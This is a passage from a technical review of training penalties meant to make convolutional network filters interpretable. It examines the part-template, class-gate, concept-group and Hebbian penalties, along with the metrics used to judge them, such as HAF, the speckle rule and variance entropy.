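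Common training techniques also change the number of detectors. Dropout randomly silences units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one. Without it, AlexNet had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation greatly reduced the number of unique detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Three more networks with different random starting weights had about as many detectors as the original, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the filters, but they did not test this.

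The number of unique detectors also depends on the number of filters. Removing AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripling conv5 from 256 to 768 filters produced many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy. Increasing the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 filters added few more. A wider network can therefore have more detectors than a narrower one even if its individual filters are no clearer.

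### A loss that gives each filter one peak

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) wanted each filter in the top layers to respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head. Their training images had class labels but no part labels, so they designed a loss that favors the activation pattern they expected from a part detector, with a single compact peak on images of one category and no activation on images of any other.

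For a feature map of n × n cells, they define n² positive templates, one for each position where the part could be. One negative template stands for "absent". The positive template for position μ has the values

t = τ × max(1 − β × distance from μ / n, −1)

Distance is counted in horizontal and vertical steps, β is about 4 and τ is a small constant. On an 8 × 8 map, in units of τ, the template is 1 at μ, 0.5 one step away, 0 two steps away, −0.5 three steps away and −1 beyond that. The negative template is −1 in every cell.

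The fit between a map and a template is the sum of the products of their matching cells. A map with a single activation of 10 has a fit of 10 with the template centred on that activation and −10 with the negative template. If the map has a second activation of 10 at least four steps away, its fit with the template centred on either activation falls to 10 − 10 = 0.

They turn the fit into a probability p(x|T) by taking its exponential and dividing by the total over all feature maps x. Every template T gets the same prior probability, 1/(n² + 1). The loss is minus the mutual information between maps and templates:

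loss = −Σ p(T) Σ p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

It splits into three parts:

loss = constant + uncertainty about whether the part is present + uncertainty about where it is

Both uncertainties are entropies conditional on the feature map. If the map has one strong peak, one template fits far better than the rest, so the position is almost certain. If it has two equal peaks far apart, two templates fit equally well, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Training can lower the loss by removing one peak.

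Zhang and colleagues assign each filter to the category that activates it most. Training pushes the filter's feature map towards the template centred on the map's strongest activation when the image belongs to that category, and towards the negative template otherwise.

They also add a mask, separate from the loss. It multiplies each map by the positive template centred on its peak and sets negative results to zero. On an 8 × 8 map, only the peak and its four neighbours remain. The mask is applied to every image during training and testing, whether or not the part is present.

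The method assumes that a shape repeated across an object is a texture rather than a part. A filter that responds to both eyes of a cat has two peaks, so the loss pushes it to drop one, although "eye" would describe the filter well. A filter can therefore be understandable without having a single peak. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two filters could represent the left and right eyes. They also acknowledge that the method does not suit textures, and the loss would push a filter for zebra stripes towards a single peak too.

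### Part scores and the effect of the mask

To test the filters, Zhang and colleagues used outlines of heads, torsos, legs and tails in photographs of six kinds of animal. They counted a match when the image region corresponding to a filter's top 0.5% of activations had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.2 with a part. A filter's part interpretability is the share of images in which it matches its best part, counting only images of its animal that show that part.

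| Network | Part interpretability, ordinary | Part interpretability, new method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.7% | 95.5% |

Each of these networks separated one animal from other images. Part interpretability rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of network and animal, while accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. When the networks distinguished all six animals, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 88.0% for VGG-M and from 89.7% to 91.6% for VGG-16. But the new networks also had an extra convolutional layer, so the loss function may not be the only reason for the gain.

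Their other measure is location instability. For the 100 images that activate a filter most, they take the distance from the filter's peak to a landmark, such as the animal's head, and divide it by the image's diagonal. The instability is the standard deviation of this distance, averaged over landmarks and filters. A shoulder detector, for example, should stay at roughly the same distance from the head. On a set of bird photographs, the instability fell from 0.150 to 0.070 for AlexNet and from 0.137 to 0.076 for VGG-16.

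A follow-up by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), added two controls: an ordinary network with an extra layer, and a network with the mask but not the filter loss. The table gives location instability in the top layer for the six animals.

| Network | Ordinary | Extra ordinary layer | Mask without loss | Mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
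| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

The mask lowers the instability by about the same amount with or without the loss. A mask cannot move the peak of its own map, so most of the effect probably comes from the mask in the layer below, which has already reduced each map the top layer receives to one small region.

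The loss does help in the lower of the two modified layers. In VGG-16, the instability there is 0.139 for the ordinary network, 0.134 with only the mask and 0.126 with both the mask and the loss. On a larger set of 30 animals, the figures are 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118. The loss therefore seems to make filters steadier, but by much less than the comparison with ordinary networks suggests.

Zhang and colleagues did not report the same control for part interpretability. The mask could matter even more there because they calculated this score from the masked maps. On a map of 13 × 13 cells, the top 0.5% of activations is less than one cell per image on average. An ordinary filter can have most of its top activations in a few images, leaving nothing to match in the rest. The mask leaves only a few cells in each image, which spreads the top activations over more images and could raise the score without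 changing what the filter detects.

### Can a stable peak be meaningless?

Some of the tests nearly repeat the training objective. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues define "semantic purity" as the share of a filter's activation that falls within the positive part of the mask. The filter loss raises it from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16. But the mask is one of the loss's own templates, and the loss directly pushes activation into its centre, so the increase shows that training worked as intended. Even after training, 43% of the activation lies outside the positive part of the mask.

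The same problem affects their comparison of categories. In one VGG-16 network, the average peak activation on a filter's own category was about 12 times the average on other categories with the loss, and about 3 times without it. The loss trained the filters to activate less on other categories, so the ratio would be expected to rise whether or not people find the filters clearer.

The best reply to this criticism is the filters' agreement with part outlines. The loss contains no information about where a head ends and a torso begins, and a filter with a stable peak on the background would score zero for part interpretability, so training with the loss did not guarantee a higher score. The score nearly doubled for AlexNet, which is evidence that the filters' peaks fall on parts of the animal more consistently than before.

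These results are weaker evidence that each filter detects a part. In the single-animal tests, Zhang and colleagues cropped the photographs to the animal and merged small parts into large ones, so that a bird's "torso" included its neck and wings. A filter that always peaked in the middle of the crop would often overlap with the torso. It would also have low location instability if the head was usually in about the same place. They did not compare their filters with a fixed region in the middle of the crop, which would have shown how much of the score comes from position alone.

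The part-template loss controls only where a filter responds, so a filter that peaks on one part may still use information from other parts. In deep layers, each cell of a feature map depends on a large area of the image, so activity on the head can carry information about the rest of the animal. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) addresses a similar problem in models that divide an object into parts. One of its losses subtracts the average of all the part features from each one, then reduces the correlation between the results, so that "leg" and "head" carry different information.

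The researchers also named the parts by hand. They labelled 56% of the filters in the cat network "eye" and 33% "nose and mouth", and 75% of those in the horse network "torso". These labels record what the researchers saw, but they don't show whether other people would choose the same names or could predict a filter's response to a new image. In the cat, cow, dog and bird networks, the named parts account for 100% of the filters, so none were labelled "unclear".

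A later method drops the requirement for a compact peak. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, who include one of the designers of the original loss, write that it could represent parts only in "ball-like areas". They divide the filters into groups and train each group to respond to the same part or region, which can be as shapeless as the sky. The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their feature maps plus 1, so it runs from 0 to 2. The loss is

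loss = −Σ over groups (similarity within the group / similarity to all filters)

Training alternates between updating the weights and regrouping the filters by similarity. Shen and colleagues considered the earlier scores too narrow for such regions, so they designed new ones to measure how consistent each filter is and how much the filters differ. The change is reasonable, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of the original method. The new scores also measure something close to what the new loss optimises.

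### Filters for single classes

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) assign filters to classes instead of parts. Their gate is a table G with one row per class and one column per filter. Every entry lies between 0 and 1, and the largest entry in each column is 1, so each filter belongs fully to at least one class. For an image of class y, the gate multiplies the output of each filter in the last convolutional layer by the filter's entry in row y, so an entry of 0 removes that output.

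Training learns the entries together with the network's weights, using the loss

loss = classification loss without the gate + λ₁ × classification loss with the gate + λ₂ × penalty if the entries of G add up to more than g

The last term keeps most entries near zero, so the gated network has to recognise each class with only a few filters. Liang and colleagues alternate between training the network with and without the gate. On CIFAR-10, they use the gate in one of every three passes through the training images. They remove the gate for testing because it needs the correct label.

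Training needs the ungated loss as well as the gated one because the gate reveals the correct class. With the gate, the network could answer correctly even if every filter fired equally on every image, but without it, such filters would be useless for telling classes apart. Filters that respond mainly to their own classes keep both losses low.

Liang and colleagues measure the result of gate training with a mutual information score. For each filter, they compute the mutual information between its average activation and each class, take the highest value, and then average these highest values over all filters. With gate training, the score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.112 to 0.160, and accuracy stayed about the same (91.7% to 91.9%). On ImageNet, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.63, and accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8%.

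The ImageNet scores are impossible under the stated definition, since even a perfect detector for one of 1,000 classes would score only 0.011 bits. The researchers may have used samples with more equal numbers of images from inside and outside each class, which would allow much higher scores. The CIFAR-10 scores are possible, but the measure is close to the training goal, which is to tie filters to classes through the gate.

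Their removal experiment has a similar weakness. When they removed the filters with a gate value above 0.5 for planes, the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network still could after they removed the 10% of its filters with the highest average activation for planes. The first result shows that the gated filters affect the output, which a selectivity score cannot show. But training with the gate had forced the network to recognise planes from those filters, and the researchers chose which filters to remove by different rules in the two networks.

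The most independent test uses outlines of whole animals, which training did not include. Liang and colleagues treated each filter's strongest activations as a guess at the animal's outline. For cats, the average IoU rose from 0.38 without the gate to 0.47 with it, and the share of images with an IoU of at least 0.3 rose from 70% to 86%. The gate-trained filters therefore seem to match the animal better and respond less to the background. However, the two networks also had different layers frozen during training, so the gate may not explain the whole difference.

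Even a perfect result on this test would not show what each filter detects within its class. In the CIFAR-10 networks, each class typically had about six filters of its own. Someone who knows that six filters all respond to planes still doesn't know whether one detects wings and another detects sky. Shen and colleagues make the same criticism, that class-specific filters do not represent parts or regions. Liang and colleagues did not test whether people understood the filters better.

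*PICNN* (2023) continues this approach by sorting filters into one cluster per class while the network trains. *Distributed Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2026) describes a separate network for each class, with a loss meant to prevent responses to anything outside that class. Its author withholds the details of the loss because no patent protects it, and supplies only a trained network for other researchers to test. They cannot repeat the training, so the work adds little evidence about penalties.

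### Groups of filters that share a concept

*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) presents Concept Group Learning, which divides each layer's filters into equal groups before training and pushes the filters in a group to respond to the same places. Its penalties use neither class labels nor part labels, and it does not specify in advance what kind of thing a filter should detect.

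They first convert each feature map into values between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that the filter is active at each position. For two such maps a and b, the group penalty uses the distance

D = 2|a − b| / (|a| + |b| + |a − b|)

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute values. If every value is 0 or 1, D equals 1 − IoU. For example, two filters that are each active at 10 positions and share 5 of them differ at 10 positions. D is then 20/30, or 0.67, and the IoU is 5/15, or 0.33.

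A spatial penalty measures how far a filter's activity spreads around its average position. The third penalty, the block norm, replaces ordinary weight decay, which keeps weights small. The block norm adds up the overall size of the weights in each group, so training tends to shrink some groups almost to zero and keep a few large ones.

Varshneya and colleagues evaluated the networks with Network Dissection. The table gives the number of unique detectors, summed over five layers, and the share of images each network classified correctly.

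| Network and training images | Ordinary | Block norm only | All three penalties | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, scenes | 130 | 173 | 185 | 51.1% | 50.5% |
| AlexNet with batch normalisation, scenes | 148 | 157 | 166 | 51.3% | 50.5% |
| VGG-16, scenes | 315 | not reported | 332 | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 136 | 137 | 141 | 56.3% | 55.1% |
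| VGG-16, ImageNet | 259 | not reported | 266 | 71.8% | 70.6% |

They write that accuracy fell by less than 1% in each case, but both ImageNet networks lost about 1.2 percentage points. Only AlexNet on scenes gained many detectors, and the block norm accounts for 43 of the 55 additional ones. The block norm acts only on the size of the weights. The two penalties designed to make filters respond to the same places or to a compact region contributed much less.

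The smaller gains are hard to interpret because the researchers used downloaded models as the ordinary networks instead of training matching ones themselves. Among the downloaded models, AlexNet has 18 more detectors with batch normalisation than without it. Bau and colleagues found the opposite, which suggests that other differences in training can shift the count by at least 18. Four of the five gains are no larger than that.

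Network Dissection is, however, a fairly independent test of this method. Training never used the Broden labels, and making the filters in a group more alike should lower the number of unique detectors, because duplicates count only once. The spatial penalty could still raise the score simply because compact activations usually overlap an object's outline better than scattered ones.

A test on artificial images gives clearer evidence because the researchers knew every concept in advance. Each image contained two shapes, each a square, circle or triangle in red, green or blue. The three colours, three shapes and nine combinations make 15 concepts. The researchers trained a small network only to detect whether an image contained a square. Its second layer had detectors for 10 of the 15 concepts with weight decay, 12 with the block norm and 14 with all three penalties.

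The penalties therefore made more of the known concepts visible in single filters, including some that the task did not require. When the labels named every combination of shapes and colours, the network recovered the concepts well without a penalty. The researchers compared examples of filter activity themselves and judged that the new filters focused more on meaningful regions, but here too they did not test whether people could understand the filters better.

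### Newer alternatives to filter penalties

Later surveys repeat the claim that these losses make filters interpretable. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes the part-template loss as "yielding interpretable convolutional layers". *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) lists it alongside the class-specific and compositional methods. The word "interpretable" describes the aim of these methods better than it describes the evidence for them, because much of the improvement in location instability came from the mask.

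Some newer work builds the structure into the network and drops the extra penalties. Carretero et al. (2026), in *OPAL*, match image regions to prototypes, which are learned reference patterns for each class. They fix the prototypes at right angles to one another and make them compete for places in the image. They report that the method finds distinctive object parts without part labels and is more accurate than the corresponding ordinary networks on five datasets of closely related classes. If these results hold up, part-based structure does not have to reduce accuracy.

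Researchers can also split a polysemantic filter after training. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of channel 1660 in a ResNet-50, which responds strongly to parts of both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The paper's algorithm replaces this channel with two, one responding much more to the clocks and the other to the cauliflowers. The method handles only a specific kind of polysemantic channel, but because the two concepts are known beforehand, researchers can check directly whether it has separated them.

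Checking whether a filter matches one pattern requires more than the images that activate it most. *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* shows images at evenly spaced ranks from the strongest activation to the weakest. Many of the filters it examines respond to noise, and even those that respond to one specific pattern do not do so consistently across the range.

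## The Hebbian penalty study and its two filter metrics

The penalties described so far use class labels, templates or groups to decide what a filter should respond to. *NM-Hebb* (Miličević and Grbić, 2025) uses a simpler penalty that compares two averages, and reports that it helps make networks more accurate and more interpretable. Part of the evidence comes from two filter metrics. The high-activation fraction (HAF) is the share of images on which a filter's peak activation comes close to its highest recorded peak. The speckle rate is the share of filters whose kernels look like noise.

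Both metrics improved sharply in ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image classifier. But simple examples show that HAF can improve without a filter becoming easier to understand, and that easily understood filters can score badly on either metric.

### The penalty and the two training phases

The penalty takes its name from Hebb's rule in neuroscience, under which the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. For one layer of the network,

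penalty = average over filters of (mean activation − mean kernel weight)²

The mean activation covers every position in every image of a training batch, and the mean weight covers all the weights in the filter's kernels. In ResNet-18, Miličević and Grbić apply the penalty to the last 3×3 layer in the second of the network's four stages. This layer has 128 filters with 128 kernels each, so every filter has 1,152 weights.

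The average of so many weights is usually close to zero, because positive and negative weights cancel. Under a common default initialization, a layer of this size starts with random weights between about −0.03 and 0.03, and their average typically differs from zero by 0.0005. If the average stays small during training, the penalty is roughly the square of the mean activation. A filter with a mean activation of 0.5 then adds about 0.25 to the sum, and halving its mean activation reduces that contribution to about 0.06.

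The penalty is only loosely connected to Hebb's rule. When a filter's mean activation is above its mean weight, training lowers the penalty mainly by reducing the weights on inputs that are active at the same time as the filter (leaving aside batch normalisation), whereas Hebb's rule would increase them. The penalty also has no term for how the weights are arranged. Shuffling the nine weights of an edge kernel turns it into noise but leaves its mean weight the same, so the penalty can affect kernel shape only indirectly.

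Miličević and Grbić multiply the penalty by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network they call a neuromodulator computes from the classification loss. They describe it as a gate that opens when the loss is high. However, training adjusts the gate to lower the total loss, and because the penalty is never negative, closing the gate can only lower the total. They do not report the gate's values during training, so it is unclear how strongly the penalty acted.

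The first phase of training minimises the classification loss plus the gated penalty. The second phase continues from the resulting network and uses pairs of images:

loss = classification losses + λ₁ × pair loss + gate × (λ₂ × squared change in weights since phase 1 + λ₃ × Hebbian penalty)

The pair loss compares the lists of numbers the network produces for two images just before the final classification. If the images belong to the same class, the loss is the squared distance between the lists. If they belong to different classes, the loss is zero when the lists are at least a set margin apart, and otherwise the square of the shortfall. The second phase therefore gathers each class into a cluster and pushes the clusters apart, while the penalty on weight changes keeps the weights near their phase 1 values.

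### The ResNet-18 results

With both phases, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 88.7% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10, from 66.1% to 74.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 51.0% to 60.0% on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the filter measurements, and its last column shows how many of the 512 filters Network Dissection matched to a texture.

| Images and training | Speckle rate | HAF | Texture detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 64% | 0.480 | 74 |
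| CIFAR-10, phase 1 | 28% | 0.271 | 285 |
| CIFAR-10, both phases | 18% | 0.189 | 314 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 67% | 0.520 | 58 |
| CIFAR-100, phase 1 | 22% | 0.205 | 185 |
| CIFAR-100, both phases | 17% | 0.195 | 201 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 9% | 0.38 | 65 |
| Tiny ImageNet, phase 1 | 4.0% | 0.226 | 210 |
| Tiny ImageNet, both phases | 1.6% | 0.197 | 225 |

The cleanest comparison is between ordinary training and phase 1, which adds only the gated penalty. Phase 2 adds the pair loss, the term for changed weights and up to 50 or 60 more passes through the training images, so any of these could explain its effect. Most of the improvement came in phase 1. On CIFAR-10, the speckle rate fell by 36 percentage points in phase 1 and 46 overall, while the number of texture detectors rose by 211 in phase 1 and 240 overall.

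The differences are large, and all three measures improved on all three datasets. The texture count is fairly independent of the penalty, since training did not use Network Dissection's labels. But the filter measurements in each row come from a single network. Miličević and Grbić trained five networks from different random starts and averaged their accuracy, but measured the filters only in the network with the median accuracy. Bau and colleagues found similar detector counts across random starts, so chance probably does not explain an increase from 74 to 285. How much HAF and the speckle rate vary between runs is unknown.

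The measurements also come from different layers. HAF and the speckle rate describe the 128 filters of the penalised layer, while the texture counts describe the 512 filters of the network's final block. This makes it impossible to check whether the filters with a low HAF are the ones that match a concept, which is the most basic test of HAF as a proxy.

Miličević and Grbić counted only textures because Network Dissection's other categories gave negligible matches for networks trained on such small images. They required an IoU of at least 0.05, which they call the standard threshold, but Bau and colleagues used 0.04. If many filters in the ordinary network score between the two values, a threshold of 0.04 would show a smaller increase in the texture count.

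Miličević and Grbić also counted filters instead of distinct concepts, so the 314 detectors could all match the same few textures. In AlexNet's conv5, people accepted only 39% of the texture labels. The increase could still be real if the acceptance rate is similar with and without the penalty, but they did not ask people to check labels or predict activations.

The speckle rate does not follow the number of detectors across datasets. The ordinary Tiny ImageNet network had a speckle rate of only 9%, half that of the CIFAR-10 network after both phases, but it had 65 texture detectors, while the CIFAR-10 network had 314. The penalty more than tripled the number of detectors in the Tiny ImageNet network, even though that network's speckle rate had little room to fall. The comparison covers only three datasets and two different layers, so it can't settle whether the speckle rate predicts the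 number of detectors.

Short training may partly explain the high speckle rates on CIFAR. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, regard random-looking kernels as a sign that a network has had too little training or none. Miličević and Grbić trained on 40,000 CIFAR images for up to 50 passes in batches of 128, or about 15,600 weight updates. For Tiny ImageNet, they used 100,000 images for up to 60 passes in batches of 64, or about 94,000 updates.

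The network with six times as many updates had a far lower speckle rate. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was also not especially accurate, since a much smaller ResNet-20 reached 91.6% on CIFAR-10 in *The Power of Linear Combinations* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023). The number of updates is only a possible explanation, because the datasets differ in other ways too. Training the ordinary network for longer would test whether the penalty merely speeds up a change that would have happened anyway.

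### HAF in simple cases

HAF uses a filter's peak activation on each image:

HAF = images with a peak of at least 0.8 × the highest peak / all images

A lower HAF counts as more selective. The formula doesn't use class or concept labels, so a filter that responds strongly to a random tenth of the images gets the same HAF as a perfect detector for one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. A perfect animal detector would score 0.6, because six of the classes are animals. That is worse than the ordinary network's 0.480, even though the detector's function is easy to describe. A filter that detects vertical edges might score even worse, since most photographs contain a strong vertical edge.

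The highest peak sets the threshold, so a single image can greatly change HAF. Suppose a filter peaks at 1.0 on half of 10,000 images and at 0.1 on the rest. The threshold is 0.8 and HAF is 0.5. Adding one image with a peak of 1.3, without changing the filter, raises the threshold to 1.04. Only the new image passes, and HAF falls to 0.0001.

HAF can also be extremely low when the peaks are random. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which higher peaks become steadily rarer, the highest of 10,000 is usually about 10 times the average. Only about six images reach at least 80% of it, so HAF is about 0.0006. With 1,000 images it would be about 0.004. HAF therefore depends on the number of images, and Miličević and Grbić do not say which images they used.

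The reported values are hundreds of times higher, which implies that the filters' peaks varied little from image to image. If a filter's peaks over 10,000 images follow a normal distribution, a HAF of 0.480 means their standard deviation is about 7% of their average, and a HAF of 0.189 means it is about 9%. The reported drop could therefore come from a small increase in spread. Because the table gives one figure for the whole layer, the drop could also come from large changes in a few filters.

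A filter that never activates has an HAF of 1, because its highest peak is zero and every image meets the threshold of 0.8 × 0. This is the score for the least selective filter possible, so a network with many inactive filters would have a high average HAF for that reason alone.

### The speckle rule on a 3×3 kernel

The speckle rule uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites a kernel as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, which is how rapidly it alternates between high and low weights, and an orientation. The power of a wave measures how much it contributes. Miličević and Grbić first shift and rescale each kernel so that its weights have a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then call the kernel speckle if it meets two conditions:

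- at least 60% of its power lies beyond half the maximum radius, meaning that high frequencies dominate
- the resultant length of its orientations is at most 0.20, meaning that no direction stands out

The resultant length is calculated by representing each wave's share of the power as an arrow and adding the arrows. It is 1 if all the power lies in one direction and 0 if the arrows cancel.

The published text does not explain how to apply this rule to a filter made of 128 kernels, or whether to pad each kernel with zeros before the transform. The simplest reading is to transform a single 3×3 kernel without padding, which gives a 3×3 grid of points. The middle point represents the kernel's average and is zero after centring. The other eight points lie at a distance of 1 or √2 from the middle. Half the maximum radius is √2 / 2, about 0.71, so all the remaining power lies beyond it.

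Every 3×3 kernel therefore meets the frequency condition, however smooth it is, and only orientation decides the result. The eight points form four opposite pairs, at 0°, 90°, 45° and 135°. If p is the share of power at each angle,

resultant length = √[(p₀ − p₉₀)² + (p₄₅ − p₁₃₅)²]

The table applies this formula to five kernels with a known function.

| Kernel | p₀ | p₉₀ | p₄₅ | p₁₃₅ | Resultant length | Result |
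|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge (three rows of −1, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | passes |
| Sobel edge (the same, with the middle row doubled) | 0.89 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.89 | passes |
| Copy (1 in the centre, 0 elsewhere) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | speckle |
| Blur (rows 1, 2, 1; 2, 4, 2; 1, 2, 1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | speckle |
| Laplacian (−4 in the centre, 1 on each side, 0 in the corners) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | speckle |

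The copy kernel reproduces its input unchanged, the blur kernel smooths it, and the Laplacian detects small spots. The rule labels all three as speckle because they are symmetrical, even though none of them is noise.

Trained networks do contain round kernels. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes earlier work that took millions of trained kernels from networks that process each channel separately and sorted them into a few classes. These classes resemble Gaussian functions (smooth round blobs) and their derivatives, which include edge detectors. Replacing the learned kernels with idealised versions of these shapes gave almost the same accuracy.

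The frequency condition is more useful for larger kernels. It can separate noise from a wide, smooth blob on a 7×7 grid, but not on a 3×3 grid. On the 7×7 grid, 36 of the 48 non-central points lie beyond half the maximum radius. Noise has about 75% of its power at those points on average, while the blob has far less.

How the rule treats real noise depends on how it handles the channels. If it scores each kernel separately, it would pass about 84% of pure noise, because a random 3×3 kernel usually leans in some direction by chance. This figure assumes that the kernel's nine weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution. The four shares of power are then equally likely to take any combination of values that add up to 1, and the resultant length is at most 0.20, too low to pass, in about 16% of cases.

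Summing the power over all 128 kernels of a filter gives the opposite result. The chance directions average out, so each angle gets close to a quarter of the power and nearly every noise filter counts as speckle. But a filter with a clear structure in every channel can also count as speckle. If half its kernels detect vertical edges and the other half horizontal edges, p₀ and p₉₀ are both 0.5 and the resultant length is 0. A corner detector could combine edges in this way.

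Miličević and Grbić probably added up the power across each filter's kernels. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a speckle rate of 64%, far above the 16% that pure noise would give if each kernel were scored separately. The lowest rate, 1.56%, equals 2 filters out of 128, which also suggests one score per filter, but the 3.96% for phase 1 is not a whole number of filters, so this is not certain. If so, the fall in the speckle rate shows that more filters put their power in one main direction. The kernels did change, but not necessarily from noise to structure.

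Zero-padding each kernel would give a finer grid of frequencies, and the first condition would then exclude some kernels. A flat spectrum would have about 61% of its power beyond half the maximum radius, just above the cut-off. The blur kernel would still count as speckle, with about 72% of its power beyond that radius after centring, and the Laplacian would have about 90%. Miličević and Grbić promise to release their code once a journal accepts the paper, and the code should show which version they used.

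It is also unclear what orientation means in the penalised layer, whose inputs are the feature maps of earlier filters. If one of those maps marks fur, an edge kernel applied to it detects places with fur on one side and none on the other. A blob kernel detects patches of fur, which is at least as easy to understand. A preference for oriented kernels makes more sense in the first layer, where the input is the image.

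### Why the penalty might lower HAF

Since the mean weight is close to zero, the penalty pushes the mean activation down. A filter can lower its mean activation by responding to fewer images, which would probably lower HAF, or by halving every activation, which would not change HAF.

Lowering a filter's bias reduces both its peaks and its HAF without changing its kernel. Suppose the peaks are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The threshold, at 80% of the highest peak, is 8, and HAF is 0.2. Lowering the bias by 5 reduces the highest peak to 5 and the threshold to 4. Only images with an original peak of at least 9 now reach the threshold, so HAF falls to 0.1. The class selectivity index shares this weakness.

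Whether this happens in ResNet-18 depends on where the researchers measured the activation, which the published formula does not specify. The network batch-normalises the penalised layer's output, adds an earlier layer's output, and then applies the ReLU.

If they measured the mean before batch normalisation, the next step removes it, so lowering it would not make the filter more selective. If they measured it directly afterwards, the mean equals a bias that normally starts at zero, so the penalty would have little to correct. A mean near zero requires the output to be weak or mostly inactive only if it is measured after the ReLU, where activations cannot be negative. The pressure towards low activity is therefore a plausible explanation for the lower HAF, but the paper does not test it.

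Selectivity can also rise without any such penalty. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) compared two optimisers, which update the weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same step size for every weight, while Adam adapts the step size to each weight's recent history.

Their measure of selectivity has the same form as HAF but a much lower threshold. A filter's "universality" is the share of images on which its peak exceeds 0.001 of its highest peak, and its selectivity is 100% minus that share. The threshold matters a great deal. The filter with random exponential peaks looks extremely selective by HAF, at 0.0006, but its universality is about 99%, so its selectivity by this measure is only about 1%.

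In one of the later layers of a seven-layer CIFAR-100 network, training with Adam produced only negative batch normalisation biases, while SGD produced some positive ones. A negative bias means the filter activates only when its input is well above average. If the normalised values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a bias of −1 makes the filter active at 16% of positions, compared with 50% for a bias of zero. The filters trained with Adam were therefore more selective, although the training did not explicitly encourage selectivity.

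Some of these filters then stopped activating. An L2 penalty, which keeps weights small, acts on a filter at every update, but the classification loss affects the filter only when it is active. The weights of a rarely active filter can therefore shrink until it never activates. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate Adam and SGD networks both had a test error of 10.5%, but 71% of the filters in the Adam network never activated on the training images, while every filter in the SGD network activated on at least one. The L2 penalty was ten times stronger in the Adam network, but with equal penalties Adam still produced far more inactive filters.

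Mehta and colleagues also saw more selective filters when each batch contained more images. They attribute this to selective filters receiving more frequent updates from the classification loss, so that fewer of them shrank to nothing. The average selectivity of a layer therefore depends partly on which filters remain active.

Miličević and Grbić used SGD with the same settings throughout, so the optimiser does not explain their results for the Hebbian penalty. But if changing the optimiser or batch size can alter selectivity, a lower HAF is weak evidence that training has produced clearer concepts. Researchers who compare penalties need to keep these settings the same and report how many filters are inactive.

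### Other measures of kernel shape

Gavrikov and Keuper's *CNN Filter DB* takes a different approach to finding noise. They collected more than 1.4 billion 3×3 kernels from 647 trained networks and scored whole layers instead of single kernels. For each layer, they find the nine patterns that best account for the differences among its kernels, and calculate the share of the variance, a, that each pattern explains. Their variance entropy is

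H = −Σ a log₁₀ a

If all the kernels are stronger or weaker versions of one pattern, H is 0. If all nine patterns matter equally, as in random kernels, H reaches its maximum of about 0.95. They call a layer random when its H exceeds a threshold, which for large layers is also about 0.95. H averaged 0.69 over all the layers they collected.

This measure avoids the speckle rule's mistake with round kernels. A layer of Laplacians that differ only in strength has an entropy of 0, so it does not count as random, but the speckle rule would reject every kernel in it. The two measures also imply different standards for a good layer. A layer of vertical edge detectors that differ only in strength would have a perfect speckle rate of 0%, but Gavrikov and Keuper would call it degenerate because the kernels repeat one another.

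They used the entropy to look for signs of poor training, excess capacity and weak robustness. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause errors) had more varied kernels and fewer near-zero ones. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022) found that these differences shrink on more complex datasets. Robustness and interpretability are separate goals, and a layer with varied kernels could be harder for a person to describe than one with many duplicates.

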